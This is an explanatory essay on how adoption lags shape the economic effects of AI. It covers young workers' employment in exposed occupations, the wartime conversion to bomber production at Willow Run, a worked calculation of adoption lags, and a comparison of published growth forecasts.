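Far fewer people know how to rebuild a process around AI than know how to use it. An insurer might teach 2,000 adjusters to use an AI assistant in a month, for example, but spend a year looking for someone who has redesigned a claims department. Hobler's *Worker Mobility and the Diffusion of Radical Technologies* (2025) models firms and workers who learn a new technology from each other, and fits the model to LinkedIn data on the spread of predictive AI in American firms. When few people have the expertise, adoption can depend on how easily those people change employers. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that firms gained from hiring people who had worked at companies experienced with AI.

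### Fewer jobs for young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no widespread job losses from AI in records from the payroll company ADP, which covered between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month up to June 2026. But since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

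Firms reduced the number of young people in exposed jobs by hiring fewer of them, not by dismissing more, and pay changed little. Growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss, leaving total employment in this age group about 2% lower. The adjustment was gradual, with new workers going elsewhere and existing ones staying. It was also small, because the drop in exposed jobs equals about 6% of the age group's employment over three and a half years. The group is under a tenth of the sample, so the drop amounts to less than 0.2% of the workforce a year.

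Economists disagree about how much of the gap AI caused. One rival explanation is remote work, which may have made firms less willing to hire beginners. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, and allowing for remote work reduces that estimate only to 15 points.

Education explains more of the gap. Comparing occupations with similar shares of college graduates halved it to about 9 points. Controlling for education, remote work and exposure to interest rates together reduced it to 8 points, no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The job market for graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI may also affect graduates most because it is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's real effect. A similar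 gap in jobs that do not require a degree supports the view that AI is a cause.

The timing is also ambiguous. SIEPR, an economics institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found hiring of exposed young workers falling in the United States and Britain from 2022, but ChatGPT appeared only at the end of November that year. The gap between exposed and less exposed occupations had already widened during the pandemic, although by late 2022 it was back to about its earlier size. National surveys also show a smaller divergence than the ADP records.

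The best evidence that AI contributed to the losses is where they occurred. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors used data on Claude usage to separate occupations where AI mostly does the task from those where it mostly assists the worker. Young workers lost ground only in the first group, and the effect shrank steadily with age. A general slump in graduate hiring would not obviously produce that pattern. The researchers describe their findings as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused. AI probably explains some of the gap, but not necessarily most of it.

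### Where the next experts come from

A small loss of junior jobs could matter more later, because people often become experts by doing junior work. The economist Jason Furman held a junior job at the White House Council of Economic Advisers in the 1990s and chaired the council from 2013 to 2017. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimates that AI under senior direction could do 95% of his work in the junior job, which was mostly analysis and drafting. It could not do the chair's work of briefing the president, testifying to Congress and persuading people in meetings. But he credits the junior job, and his mentors there, with making him who he is.

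Suppose an insurer's adjusters take eight years to learn to settle disputed injury claims, and then settle them for 25 years. If the insurer halves its intake of trainees for five years, the number of experts stays the same for eight years, then falls to 10% below normal over the next five. The insurer will have saved a lot of money if AI can settle disputed claims by then. Otherwise, it will be short of the people whose number limits how many claims it can process.

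Firms can redesign junior jobs instead of cutting them. Fuller describes a large technology company that found many of its senior engineers lacked experience in sales and product management. It kept hiring junior engineers but added regular introductions to both fields, so beginners now do work that once came in a second or third job. The economist Doug Elmendorf doubts that most companies will do this unless it is profitable. In insurance, for example, trained adjusters can leave for a competitor, so each insurer does better if the others train the beginners, and the industry may end up with too few trained adjusters.

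### Whether AI speeds up learning

AI might relieve this shortage by helping people learn faster. In the customer-support study, the AI assistant helped inexperienced and less skilled agents most, so a firm could put new hires to work sooner. If AI supplies much of the knowledge a job requires, that job also becomes more like other jobs. Older workers might then move into it as readily as men moved into manufacturing after 1900.

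The support agents, however, were using the assistant while the researchers measured them, so they may have done better without learning the job. This hardly matters for routine chats, but an adjuster who can assess a claim only with the AI's advice cannot tell when that advice is wrong. Firms therefore need the people who supervise AI to understand the work themselves.

Faster teaching also shortens only part of a career change. A claims handler who becomes a nurse still needs supervised hours with patients, a licence and a vacancy near home. AI is probably most useful for teaching knowledge that people have written down, which is also the knowledge it can most easily apply without human workers. The work that remains for people will more often depend on skills learned through practice, which AI tutors are less able to teach. AI could therefore shorten training a great deal for workers who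 stay in their occupation and use new tools, but much less for those who have to leave it.

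## What wartime industrial conversion shows about speed

During the Second World War, American manufacturers switched to new products, trained new workers and multiplied their weapons output within about four years. In contrast, American factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, and peacetime retraining reaches only a small share of workers each year. Some forecasters of fast AI-driven growth infer that reorganization takes decades only when there is little urgency.

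The war shows that firms can very quickly change what they make, but economic historians disagree about whether this made them more productive. The government also removed several obstacles that firms adopting AI still face.

### From cars to bombers

In May 1940, as Germany invaded France, President Franklin Roosevelt asked for 50,000 military aircraft. American factories built 3,611 planes that year, according to an article quoted in Isegoria's *Similar to the dark months after Pearl Harbor* (2020). The economists Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets estimated that the country lacked the capacity to meet Roosevelt's target, as Ilzetzki (2023) recounts in *Learning by Necessity*. American factories built about 100,000 planes in 1944 alone.

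Little of this happened before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, calculates that by then barely 5% of the defence spending from 1940 to the end of the war had taken place, and factories had finished only one in twelve of the war's 300,000 aircraft. Mobilization peaked in November 1943, so the conversion took three and a half years from Roosevelt's request, or just under two from Pearl Harbor.

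The US government stopped civilian car production in February 1942, and Ford did not build civilian vehicles again until 1945. Car companies made aircraft, tanks and anti-aircraft guns instead. Washing machine manufacturers made artillery shells, and vacuum cleaner companies made bomb fuses. Many firms could keep using their old buildings, but some of the largest projects needed new ones, such as the bomber plant Ford built on farmland at Willow Run, Michigan.

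### Willow Run

Consolidated Aircraft had designed the B-24 bomber and was building it largely by hand in San Diego when Charles Sorensen, Ford's head of production, visited the factory. He compared the work to a tailor fitting a suit, and spent that night sketching a plant that would build one bomber an hour. In a memoir quoted in Strategos' *Willow Run*, he recalls making this $200 million proposal with only the pencil sketch to support it. Established aircraft manufacturers thought the rate preposterous, according to *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, an account by The Henry Ford museum. Sorensen's team divided the plane into 11 major assemblies and those into 69 smaller ones, and planned the order of work around them.

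The Army sent Ford letters of intent on 21 February 1941 and Ford broke ground on 18 April, according to a *Chronology* of the defence programme. The Washtenaw Voice's *Ypsilanti's oldest claim to fame* reports that engineers spent four months on the drawings, producing five miles of blueprints a day. The Army made eight sets of design changes to the plane between September 1940 and December 1941. Ford's methods depended on a fixed design, so each change required slow and expensive alterations to the assembly line.

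Ford finished its first B-24 within 14 months of breaking ground, according to the Washtenaw Voice. Mac's Motor City Garage's *Inside the Ford Willow Run Bomber Plant* dates the first flight to September 1942, which would be 17 months after groundbreaking. Critics thought even this was too slow and called the plant "Willit Run?". Harry Truman, then a senator leading an investigation into waste in war production, visited Willow Run, and Ford's managers told him about the design changes. According to The Henry Ford, he wanted finished bombers, not excuses.

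The plant's workers also needed housing. Ford and the government had assumed that they would commute. Airplanes Online's *B-24 Liberator Willow Run Assembly Plant* reports that the government built a freeway to the plant in 1942 and spent $20 million on a new community beside it in 1943. By the end of 1943, more than 42,000 people worked at the plant.

Ford's plant had built 8,685 B-24s by the time production ended in June 1945, but Ford needed more than three years after breaking ground to reach one bomber an hour. Building the factory and finishing the first plane took little more than a third of that time, and reaching the hourly rate took about two more years. An insurer that gets its first AI system running in a hundred days may likewise be near the start of its reorganization.

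### What made the speed possible

The United States began its wartime conversion with spare workers and factories. Unemployment was still high in 1940, after the Depression, but the economy was close to full employment by the time of Pearl Harbor. Later growth depended on moving people from other work or hiring people who had not had jobs before. At its peak, Willow Run employed more than 15,000 women.

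The government also paid for much of the new capital. The Defense Plant Corporation, a federal agency created in 1940, financed factories and leased them to manufacturers. By Field's estimates, government-owned plant and equipment equalled 8% of privately owned manufacturing capital in 1941 and 50% in 1944.

Manufacturers knew they could sell what they made. Most aircraft contracts reimbursed a company's audited costs and added a fixed fee for each plane. A firm with such a contract has almost no reason to wait for cheaper or better technology, because it does not bear the cost of adopting too early. A comparable policy for an insurer considering a $10 million reorganization would be a government promise to refund the $10 million and buy the results.

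The War Production Board coordinated military purchases, and an agency in Ohio managed the supply of airframes, engines and propellers. The Army agreed to buy standard models and modify them later in separate centres, so factories could keep building the same plane. Companies also built planes designed by other companies, as Ford did with the B-24.

In 1942 the average production worker in the median aircraft plant worked nearly 50 hours a week. By the end of that year, the median plant was using its capacity for the equivalent of about 87 hours a week, up from roughly 60 in peacetime. Workers did not accept these hours indefinitely. In December 1943 the median plant lost 9% of its working hours to absence, and in the worst month nearly 6% of its workers quit.

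Finally, the government trained managers. Between 1940 and 1945, its Training Within Industry programme sent instructors to war contractors to teach supervisors how to train new workers, improve working methods and deal with staff. For *The Dynamics and Spillovers of Management Interventions*, Bianchi and Giorcelli (2022) collected records on all 11,575 firms that applied. They explain in a 2019 draft, *Not All Management Training Is Created Equal*, that they relied on the programme assigning instructors to firms nearly at random, which makes it unlikely that better firms simply got more training. They found that training improved firms' performance and management for years and also helped the trained firms' suppliers and customers.

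A later replication, *The Dynamics and Spillovers of Management Interventions: A Comment*, reproduced the main findings. It reports that trained firms' sales were 5.3% higher in the first year, 21.7% higher after eight years and 16% higher after ten, so about a quarter of the peak gain came in the first year. The war made it possible to deliver the training quickly, but firms still needed years to get its full value, much as large firms did with computers. Higher sales do not necessarily mean higher productivity, but better management practices make a productivity gain likely here.

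### Whether factories became more productive

Field, the economic historian who objects to the category of general-purpose technologies, argues that the war lowered productivity in American manufacturing. He calculates TFP growth in the usual way, with weights of 0.3 for capital and 0.7 for labour. He adjusts the value of manufacturing output for inflation using consumer prices, measures labour by hours worked, and includes government-owned factories in capital.

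He prefers to compare 1941 with 1948, because both were essentially peacetime years. Manufacturing TFP fell by 1.4% a year between them, after growing by 3.05% a year from 1929 to 1941. Output per hour hardly grew even though capital increased much faster than hours worked, which accounts for almost all of the fall in TFP. Some of that capital was machinery for making weapons that nobody wanted in 1948, and writing it off completely would make the fall smaller.

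The decline was much steeper during the war itself. Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, estimates that TFP fell 3.7% a year from 1941 to 1944 and 5.1% a year from 1941 to 1945, which would leave it almost a fifth lower by 1945. He attributes the decline mainly to the sudden change in what factories made. Shortages also interrupted production, and firms hoarded materials. In his 2022 book on the subject, Field also cites enemy action, which cut off supplies of natural rubber and, on the East Coast, petroleum.

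Field considers the wartime figures less certain, because the government controlled prices and about 40% of manufacturing output in 1944 was munitions, which had no market price. The B-29 bomber, for example, cost about three times as much as the B-24 but flew further and carried more. Suppose a factory could build either 100 B-24s or 40 B-29s with the same resources. If a B-29 is worth three B-24s, switching to B-29s raises productivity by 20%. If it is worth two, switching lowers productivity by 20%. Government economists at the time assumed that munitions prices had not changed.

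Ilzetzki (*American Economic Review*, 2024) reaches a much more favourable conclusion about aircraft factories. He avoids the price problem by counting planes. He uses monthly reports in which manufacturers had to state how many hours of work had gone into the last plane they delivered. His data cover 61 plants, which made 83 models on 204 production lines.

More productive plants tended to get more orders, so simply comparing plants would not show whether orders raised productivity. Ilzetzki therefore used changes in military strategy. When the Army wanted more bombers and fewer trainers, bomber plants got more orders whether or not they were improving. He predicted each line's orders from the output of all the other lines making the same broad type of aircraft.

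A 10% increase in orders raised output per hour by about 3.3% within a year, and TFP by a similar amount. The effect on TFP was twice as large in plants that were using their equipment intensively at the start. Ilzetzki calls this "learning by necessity", because a plant that can't add another shift has to find a better way of working. These plants also moved more of their work to subcontractors and seem to have adopted assembly-line methods more often. The evidence on assembly lines is weaker because it relies on counting mentions of new methods in newspapers and company reports.

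Across the industry, labour and floor space grew about 2.5-fold after January 1942, while the number of planes grew 3.5-fold. Added people and space therefore account for nearly three-quarters of the growth in planes. Ilzetzki estimates that TFP rose 35% measured by number of planes and roughly 250% measured by weight. The two estimates differ because planes became much larger during the war, the same difficulty that arises with Field's bombers.

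Ilzetzki and Field appear to disagree mostly because they make different comparisons. A factory might have a productivity of 100 when it makes cars, drop to 50 when it switches to bombers, and climb to 80 over the next two years. Ilzetzki compares each production line with itself only while it makes the same model, so he would record a 60% gain. Field compares the factory before and after the switch, so he would record a 20% loss. Both would be right, and Field agrees that the cost of making a particular weapon fell as factories made more of it.

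They disagree about whether the gains lasted. Field argues that most of what factories learned applied only to products they soon stopped making. Ilzetzki found that, among plants that had been strained early in the war, those that built more aircraft filed more patents in the following decade. He has no postwar productivity data, though, and patents are a poor substitute. The training study is better evidence for lasting gains, at least in management. But it compares firms with one another, so trained firms could have outperformed the others even while manufacturing as a whole did worse.

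Field and Ilzetzki also disagree about the effects of pressure. Field argues that an economy running at its limits wastes resources because materials run short, while in Ilzetzki's account the most strained plants improve the most. A special agency looked after aircraft makers' supplies, so shortages may have done more damage in other industries, but neither economist tests this.

Field's comparison is more relevant to a growth forecast because it includes the disruption of changing over. Evidence from other wars supports him. He cites a government study that found output per hour in American manufacturing lower in 1919 than in 1914, and research by Valerie Ramey and Matthew Shapiro that found manufacturing productivity fell in the first years after later military build-ups.

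### Using the precedent for AI

The best-known use of this history is in *AI 2027*, the 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. In the scenario, governments set up special economic zones in 2028, waive regulations there, and have superintelligent AI plan production. Companies convert existing factories to make robots, which help build better factories. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare this with the wartime switch from cars to planes and tanks, "except faster" because the AI manages everything. By the end of that year, the zones produce a million robots a month.

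In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe a similar build-up, in which robots make more robots. They expect AI to raise output first by directing human workers, which is close to what the wartime instructors did for supervisors. They also expect growth in physical production to start later and proceed more slowly than progress in AI.

Good management could have saved Ford some time. AI might finish four months of drawings in days, or foresee that 42,000 workers would need housing. AI would help less with construction. Ilzetzki found that spending on aircraft factories typically took nine months to become usable floor space. Frequent improvements to the robots could also cause the same trouble as design changes did at Willow Run, unless the factories were much more flexible than Ford's.

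The comparison with ordinary firms adopting AI is weaker on almost every point:

| | American war production | Firms adopting AI |
|---|---|---|
| Spare resources | Many unemployed workers in 1940, few by late 1941 | Chips are scarce, and displaced workers may lack the right skills |
| Finance | Government paid for much of the new plant | Each firm pays for its own reorganization |
| Customers | One buyer, which covered the costs | Millions of firms and households, free to refuse |
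| Allocation | Government agencies set priorities | Firms compete for chips and expertise |
| Design | Standard models that several companies could build | Different processes in each firm, and AI models that keep changing |
| Working time | Nearly 50 hours a week in aircraft plants | Normal hours for staff, but software can run all night |
| Training | Government instructors visited firms | Mostly informal |

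Knowing what to make probably mattered most. Ford had a working bomber to copy, and its deliveries were easy to count. An insurer redesigning its claims process has no finished example to copy and may not know for a year whether the new process is better. The government could order 50,000 planes, but it would not know what to specify in an order for better claims departments.

Having one buyer also solved a coordination problem. Engine makers could expand because they knew someone would build the airframes. By contrast, a hospital that wants to send its records to an insurer's AI has to wait until the insurer can receive them, and the insurer may be waiting for the hospital.

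AI has some advantages over bombers. A firm can rent it without building a factory, and once one firm has a good process, software can transfer much of it to others. Governments could also recreate wartime conditions for particular projects, such as chip factories, power plants or robots, where they know what they want and can promise to buy it. *AI 2027* assumes they do roughly this, prompted by an arms race. The wartime precedent supports fast growth in a few kinds of physical production under those conditions, but it does not show that insurers and hospitals would reorganize equally fast.

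### Working from home in 2020

The COVID-19 pandemic is a more recent case, and it involved office work. Before the pandemic, Americans did about 5% of paid working days at home. The share rose to more than half in the spring of 2020 and later settled at a little over a quarter. Firms had owned laptops and video-calling software for years, so the obstacles to remote work had mostly been habit, distrust and the awkwardness of being the only person joining a meeting remotely. Government orders and fear of infection removed those obstacles for everyone at once.

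Some of the delay in adopting AI may be of this kind. If a firm already has a working tool and staff who know how to use it, an emergency could shorten the delay from years to weeks.

Most firms that moved to remote work changed where people worked but not the work itself. An insurance adjuster working from home opened the same claims file, applied the same approval rules and asked the same manager for permission. Using AI to settle those claims would mean changing the rules, the records and the manager's job, and the insurer had no replacements ready for any of them.

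## How many years delays would add: a worked calculation

The evidence on firms, workers and wartime factories comes in different units, such as years per project or workers retrained per year. To forecast growth from AI, we have to convert this evidence into a single number, the average time between AI being able to do a task and firms using AI for it. Including that number in the simplified growth formula behind compute-based models gives a rough estimate of how many years slow adoption would delay growth.

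### Adding a lag to the formula

In that formula, AI adds $0.5 f g_C$ to yearly growth, where $f$ is the share of labour tasks AI does and $g_C$ is the growth rate of the compute that runs it. For $f$, compute-based models use the share of tasks AI could *readily* do. Here $f$ keeps that meaning and $A$ is the share of tasks firms actually use AI for, so AI's contribution to growth is $0.5 A g_C$.

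Following Davidson's estimate of capability takeoff, $f$ rises in a straight line from 0.2 to 1 over three years, or by $r = 0.8/3 \approx 0.267$ a year. $A$ starts at 0 and closes part of the gap each year:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \frac{f - A}{T}$$

$T$ is the average adoption lag in years, which is much shorter than the time until everyone has finished adopting. If $f$ stayed constant, firms would adopt 63% of the available tasks within $T$ years and 95% within $3T$.

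The solution has two stages. If $A$ had been following $f$ for a long time, it would rise just as fast and trail it by $rT$. Subtracting that gap from $f$, and adding a term that makes $A$ start at zero, gives the path for the first three years:

$$A(t) = 0.2 + r(t - T) + (rT - 0.2)\,e^{-t/T}$$

With $T = 10$, firms use AI for only 16% of tasks at the end of year three, when it could do all of them. After that $f$ stays at 1, and the share of tasks that firms have not yet handed over shrinks by a constant proportion each year:

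$$1 - A(t) = \big(1 - A(3)\big)\,e^{-(t-3)/T}$$

Solving this for the time at which $A$ reaches a target $A^*$ gives

$$t = 3 + T \ln\frac{1 - A(3)}{1 - A^*}$$

For a target of 60% and $T = 10$, that is 3 + 10 × ln(0.839/0.4), or 10.4 years. For 95%, it is 3 + 10 × ln(0.839/0.05), or 31.2 years. If compute doubles every year, AI adds about 30% a year to growth at a share of 60%. The full equation gives 23%.

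All the years in the table count from the moment AI could readily do 20% of tasks.

| Average lag $T$ | Share in use at year 3 | Years to 60% | Years to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lag | 100% | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 1 year | 74% | 2.5 | 4.7 |
| 5 years | 29% | 5.9 | 16.3 |
| 10 years | 16% | 10.4 | 31.2 |
| 20 years | 8% | 19.5 | 61.1 |
| 10 years, falling to 4 at year 3 | 16% | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| 10 years, falling to 2 at year 3 | 16% | 4.5 | 8.6 |

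Each year of average lag delays 30% growth by about 0.9 years. Getting from that point to nearly full use takes much longer, because the last firms to adopt are the slowest.

In this formula, growth of 10% a year arrives much sooner, because it requires AI to do only 20% of tasks. Firms reach that share about 3.5 years after takeoff with a lag of ten years, and 5.7 years after takeoff with a lag of twenty.

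### Which lag fits the evidence

| $T$ | Closest evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | A software company doubled its developers' accepted code changes in ten months | It had no limit on AI spending, and its work was already digital |
| 5 years | Large firms took five to seven years to get the full return on computers | The figure leaves out the time before a firm starts |
| 10 years | Energy-intensive factories pulled ahead within about a decade of getting cheap power | Cheaper power may explain part of the gain |
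| 20 years | Electric motors went from under 5% of American factory drive in 1899 to 78% in 1929 | Motors are not reorganized factories, and many firms were waiting for cheap power |

Nobody has measured $T$ for AI. The value of 20 is the closest to an industry-wide measurement. If electric motors started at 5% of factory drive, the share without them fell from 95% to 22% in 30 years, which gives 30/ln(0.95/0.22), or about 20. The values of 1 and 5 come from firms that had already begun, so the average lag across the economy is probably longer than theirs.

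American war production is evidence for a lag of a year or two, but only under conditions that most firms adopting AI lack. The factory data on AI also don't measure $T$ directly, because they show how long adopters take to recover their losses, which can be much longer than the time they take to start using the technology.

Davidson guesses that AI's actual use would take ten years to go from 20% to more than 95% of tasks. In this calculation, that corresponds to a $T$ of about 3.5, not a lag of ten years. This is quick compared with the historical cases in the table, so his guess already assumes that firms adopt AI much faster than they adopted electricity.

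In the last two rows of results, AI takes over much of the reorganizing at year three. Cutting $T$ from 10 to 2 would be a fivefold speed-up, which is hard to get by automating only part of the work. In the earlier example of an insurer's twelve-month project, speeding up the work AI could do fivefold made the whole project only 2.5 times as fast. A 2.5-fold speed-up would cut $T$ from 10 to 4, and AI would reach 60% of tasks after six years. Cutting $T$ to 2 would also require faster approvals and decisions. There are no firm data yet to test either case.

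### What the calculation leaves out

When firms hand a task to AI that can do far more of it than people could, output jumps once. The full equation adds a term for this jump, equal to half the yearly rise in $A$ times the logarithm of how many times as much work the compute can do as the labour force. With a lag of ten years, $A$ is rising by 0.04 a year when it reaches 60%. If the compute can do ten times as much work, the term is 0.5 × 0.04 × ln 10, or nearly 5 percentage points of growth a year.

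The simplified formula also has a larger error in the opposite direction, because it lets compute make up for any shortage of human work. Davidson's stricter formulas multiply output by between $1/(1-A)$ and $1/(1-A)^3$, so after year three output grows at a rate between $1/T$ and $3/T$. A lag of ten years then means growth of 10% to 30% a year from AI, and a lag of twenty years means 5% to 15%. In this version, slow adoption both postpones fast growth and limits how fast growth can get, because all of the growth comes from handing more tasks to AI.

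Sectors will also adopt at different speeds. If half of all tasks have a lag of 2 years and the other half a lag of 18, the average is still ten years, but AI reaches 60% of tasks after about 6.8 years instead of 10.4, and 95% after almost 43 years instead of 31. Fast adopters such as software firms could therefore produce a boom long before hospitals and insurers finish adopting AI.

The calculation also assumes that slow adoption by firms doesn't slow the improvement of AI capabilities. If weak sales made investors cautious and capability takeoff took six years instead of three, AI would reach 60% of tasks after 11.8 years with a ten-year lag, only 1.4 years later than with a three-year takeoff. The delay would be longer if investors stopped funding new training runs altogether.

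### Why some economists expect 4–5% growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas accept that AI's capabilities are growing explosively, but they call economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4–5% a much more reasonable baseline. They suggest starting from how rich a country will be instead of how fast it will grow. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year, while one that becomes ten times as large in that time grows by 16.6% a year.

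They accept that standard growth theory allows an explosion, but argue that five conditions must all hold for double-digit growth:

- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things AI automates, instead of on goods and services that still need people or scarce physical inputs.
- Someone buys the additional output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy much economic value.
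- AI automates research and development, and technology improves explosively as a result.

In the calculation above, a short $T$ means quick automation. The simplified formula assumes that AI keeps its full weight in output however cheap its work becomes, and that compute doubles every year no matter who buys the results.

Moll and Imas compare AI's effect on growth to monetary policy, which works with "long and variable lags". But for lags alone to produce their baseline, in which AI adds only 2.5 points a year ten years after takeoff begins, the average lag would have to be more than a century under the simplified formula, or 40 to 120 years under the stricter version. Their case therefore depends heavily on the conditions about spending and investment, which resemble the weak-links argument that scarce tasks hold back everything else.

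Moll and Andrew Ho have staked $240,000 against fast AI-driven growth, and the philosopher William MacAskill and two others have staked $60,000 on it. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if US output per person, adjusted for inflation, is at least 15% above its previous peak in any quarter up to the end of 2033. The previous peak must be at least a year old, so a rebound from a recession does not count. MacAskill's side would profit on average if its chance of winning is above 20%, so its members need not think such growth likely.

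 Those odds favour the fast-growth side if the chance of such growth is above 20%, so its members need not think it likely.

The full equation gives growth of 15% a year when AI does about 40% of tasks and compute doubles annually. With a five-year lag, growth reaches that rate 3.9 years after AI could readily do 20% of tasks, so takeoff would have to begin by about the start of 2030 for the fast-growth side to win. With a ten-year lag it would have to begin by mid-2027, and with a twenty-year lag it would have had to begin in 2022, when AI could do far less than 20% of tasks. On these assumptions, the outcome depends at least as much on how quickly AI is adopted as on when takeoff starts.

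### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, treats adoption as a separate input. It multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect by the share of those tasks for which people use it. Its estimates for mid-2026 are 14% and 10%, so AI is involved in about 1.4% of all work. The paper then sets out three scenarios for the start of 2030 without assigning them probabilities.

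| Start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Average lag $T$ that fits this path | about 19 years | about 5 years | about 2 years |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The lags come from applying the adoption rule above to each scenario's path from mid-2026 to 2030, and are not in the paper. By this calculation, growth of 15% requires a lag of about two years across the whole economy, which only the most favourable cases support.

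In this model, slow adoption offsets progress in AI almost one for one. By its approximate formula, the extreme scenario raises total factor productivity by about 14%. If AI were just as capable but adopted only as widely as in the modest scenario, the gain would be about 5%. The model does not explain adoption. The researchers choose its path in each scenario, and firms pay nothing to reorganize.

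The model does describe how workers change jobs. AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), which employ 62% of American workers. Firms there cut jobs as AI takes over tasks and wages fall too slowly to keep everyone employed. Displaced workers look for work in both cognitive and other occupations, but a search outside their own group is normally only 17% as effective as one within it. This drops to 8% in the substantial scenario and 4% in the extreme one. Other occupations also need time to create jobs, and in the extreme scenario they advertise half of their missing positions each month.

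By 2030 in the extreme scenario, cognitive occupations have lost 21.5% of their jobs, equal to about 13% of all employment. The rise in unemployment implies that other occupations have absorbed only a little over a third of those workers. Even this may be too optimistic, because workers who switch immediately earn the new group's wage, with no discount for lost skills. For example, a claims handler who became an electrician would be as productive as any other electrician on the first day.

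Slow job changes hurt workers in this model far more than they hurt output. GDP in the extreme scenario is 32% above its path without AI. It would be 37% above if wages in cognitive work adjusted immediately, which would keep nearly everyone there employed at much lower pay, and 29% above if wages adjusted very slowly. The supply of capital affects GDP more, with gains ranging from 21% to 43% depending on how readily investors provide it.

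The simplified formula would also give about 15 points of growth from AI at a 30% share, but the match with the extreme scenario is partly a coincidence. Most of the growth in Korinek and colleagues' model comes from handing new tasks to AI, as in the stricter version above, so it would fade once adoption slowed. They stop at 2030 largely because they leave out robots and physical work.

### Whether forecasters disagree about AI or about adoption

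*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, by the economist Tom Cunningham (2025), collects published estimates of AI's effect on growth. The lowest is Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points a year. Goldman Sachs expects 1.5 points a year for ten years after widespread adoption. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh simulate growth of about 18% a year if AI can do everything within 20 years, and Epoch AI's GATE model produces 30% by 2035. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, does not personally expect the United States to average 30% growth over the next ten years.

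Some of these forecasts include long lags. Goldman Sachs notes that productivity booms have historically started about 20 years after a breakthrough, when roughly half of businesses had adopted the technology. Treating that as half of all tasks gives a $T$ of about 29 years. The Penn Wharton Budget Model assumes that 40–50% of workers use AI by the end of the first decade, which gives a $T$ of 14 to 20 years. Both estimates of $T$ are probably too low, because a worker or business that uses AI may use it for few tasks. GATE has no such lag, so part of the gap between the highest and lowest forecasts comes from adoption.

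Cunningham nevertheless concluded that forecasters disagree mainly about how capable AI will become, and much less about how fast it will spread or how well it can replace human work. His list partly supports this, because Acemoglu expects AI to affect under 5% of tasks in ten years, while the two highest forecasts assume it will eventually do nearly all of them. But Acemoglu's figure depends on which tasks are profitable to automate, which depends on the cost of adoption as well as what AI can do.

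Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, quote Cunningham's conclusion and reach the opposite one. They asked economists, AI experts and skilled forecasters how likely AI progress was to be slow, moderate or rapid by 2030. They also asked how fast the US economy would grow, both overall and if progress was rapid. In the rapid case, AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks, at no greater cost.

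They then split the variation in economists' forecasts of growth in 2030 into its sources. Most of it came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16.1% from disagreement about growth at a given level of AI progress, and only 0.3% from disagreement about the pace of AI progress.

That comparison is less decisive than it looks. The economists' median forecast for 2030 was 2.0% growth with slow AI progress and 3.3% with rapid progress. People who expect such a small difference will forecast similar growth whatever they believe about AI, so disagreement about AI can't contribute much to their total disagreement. Cunningham's list also includes people who expect growth several times higher, and a survey of economists mostly leaves them out. Both conclusions can be right about the people they cover. Moll and Imas fit the survey's pattern because they share the technologists' view of AI but reject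 their view of the economy.

Some of the economists were cautious partly because electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey. In the rapid case, the economists' median forecast was that AI would assist with 24% of work hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050. This implies a $T$ of about 29 years if AI could help with all work by 2030.

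But the economists still expected growth of only 3.5% in 2050, when AI would be assisting with most work. The simplified formula gives about 30% at that level of use. Part of the gap is because AI adds much less by assisting with an hour of work than by doing it. The rest has to come from the work that still needs people, or from limits on machines, energy and demand. It cannot come from slow adoption, because most of the adoption would already have happened.
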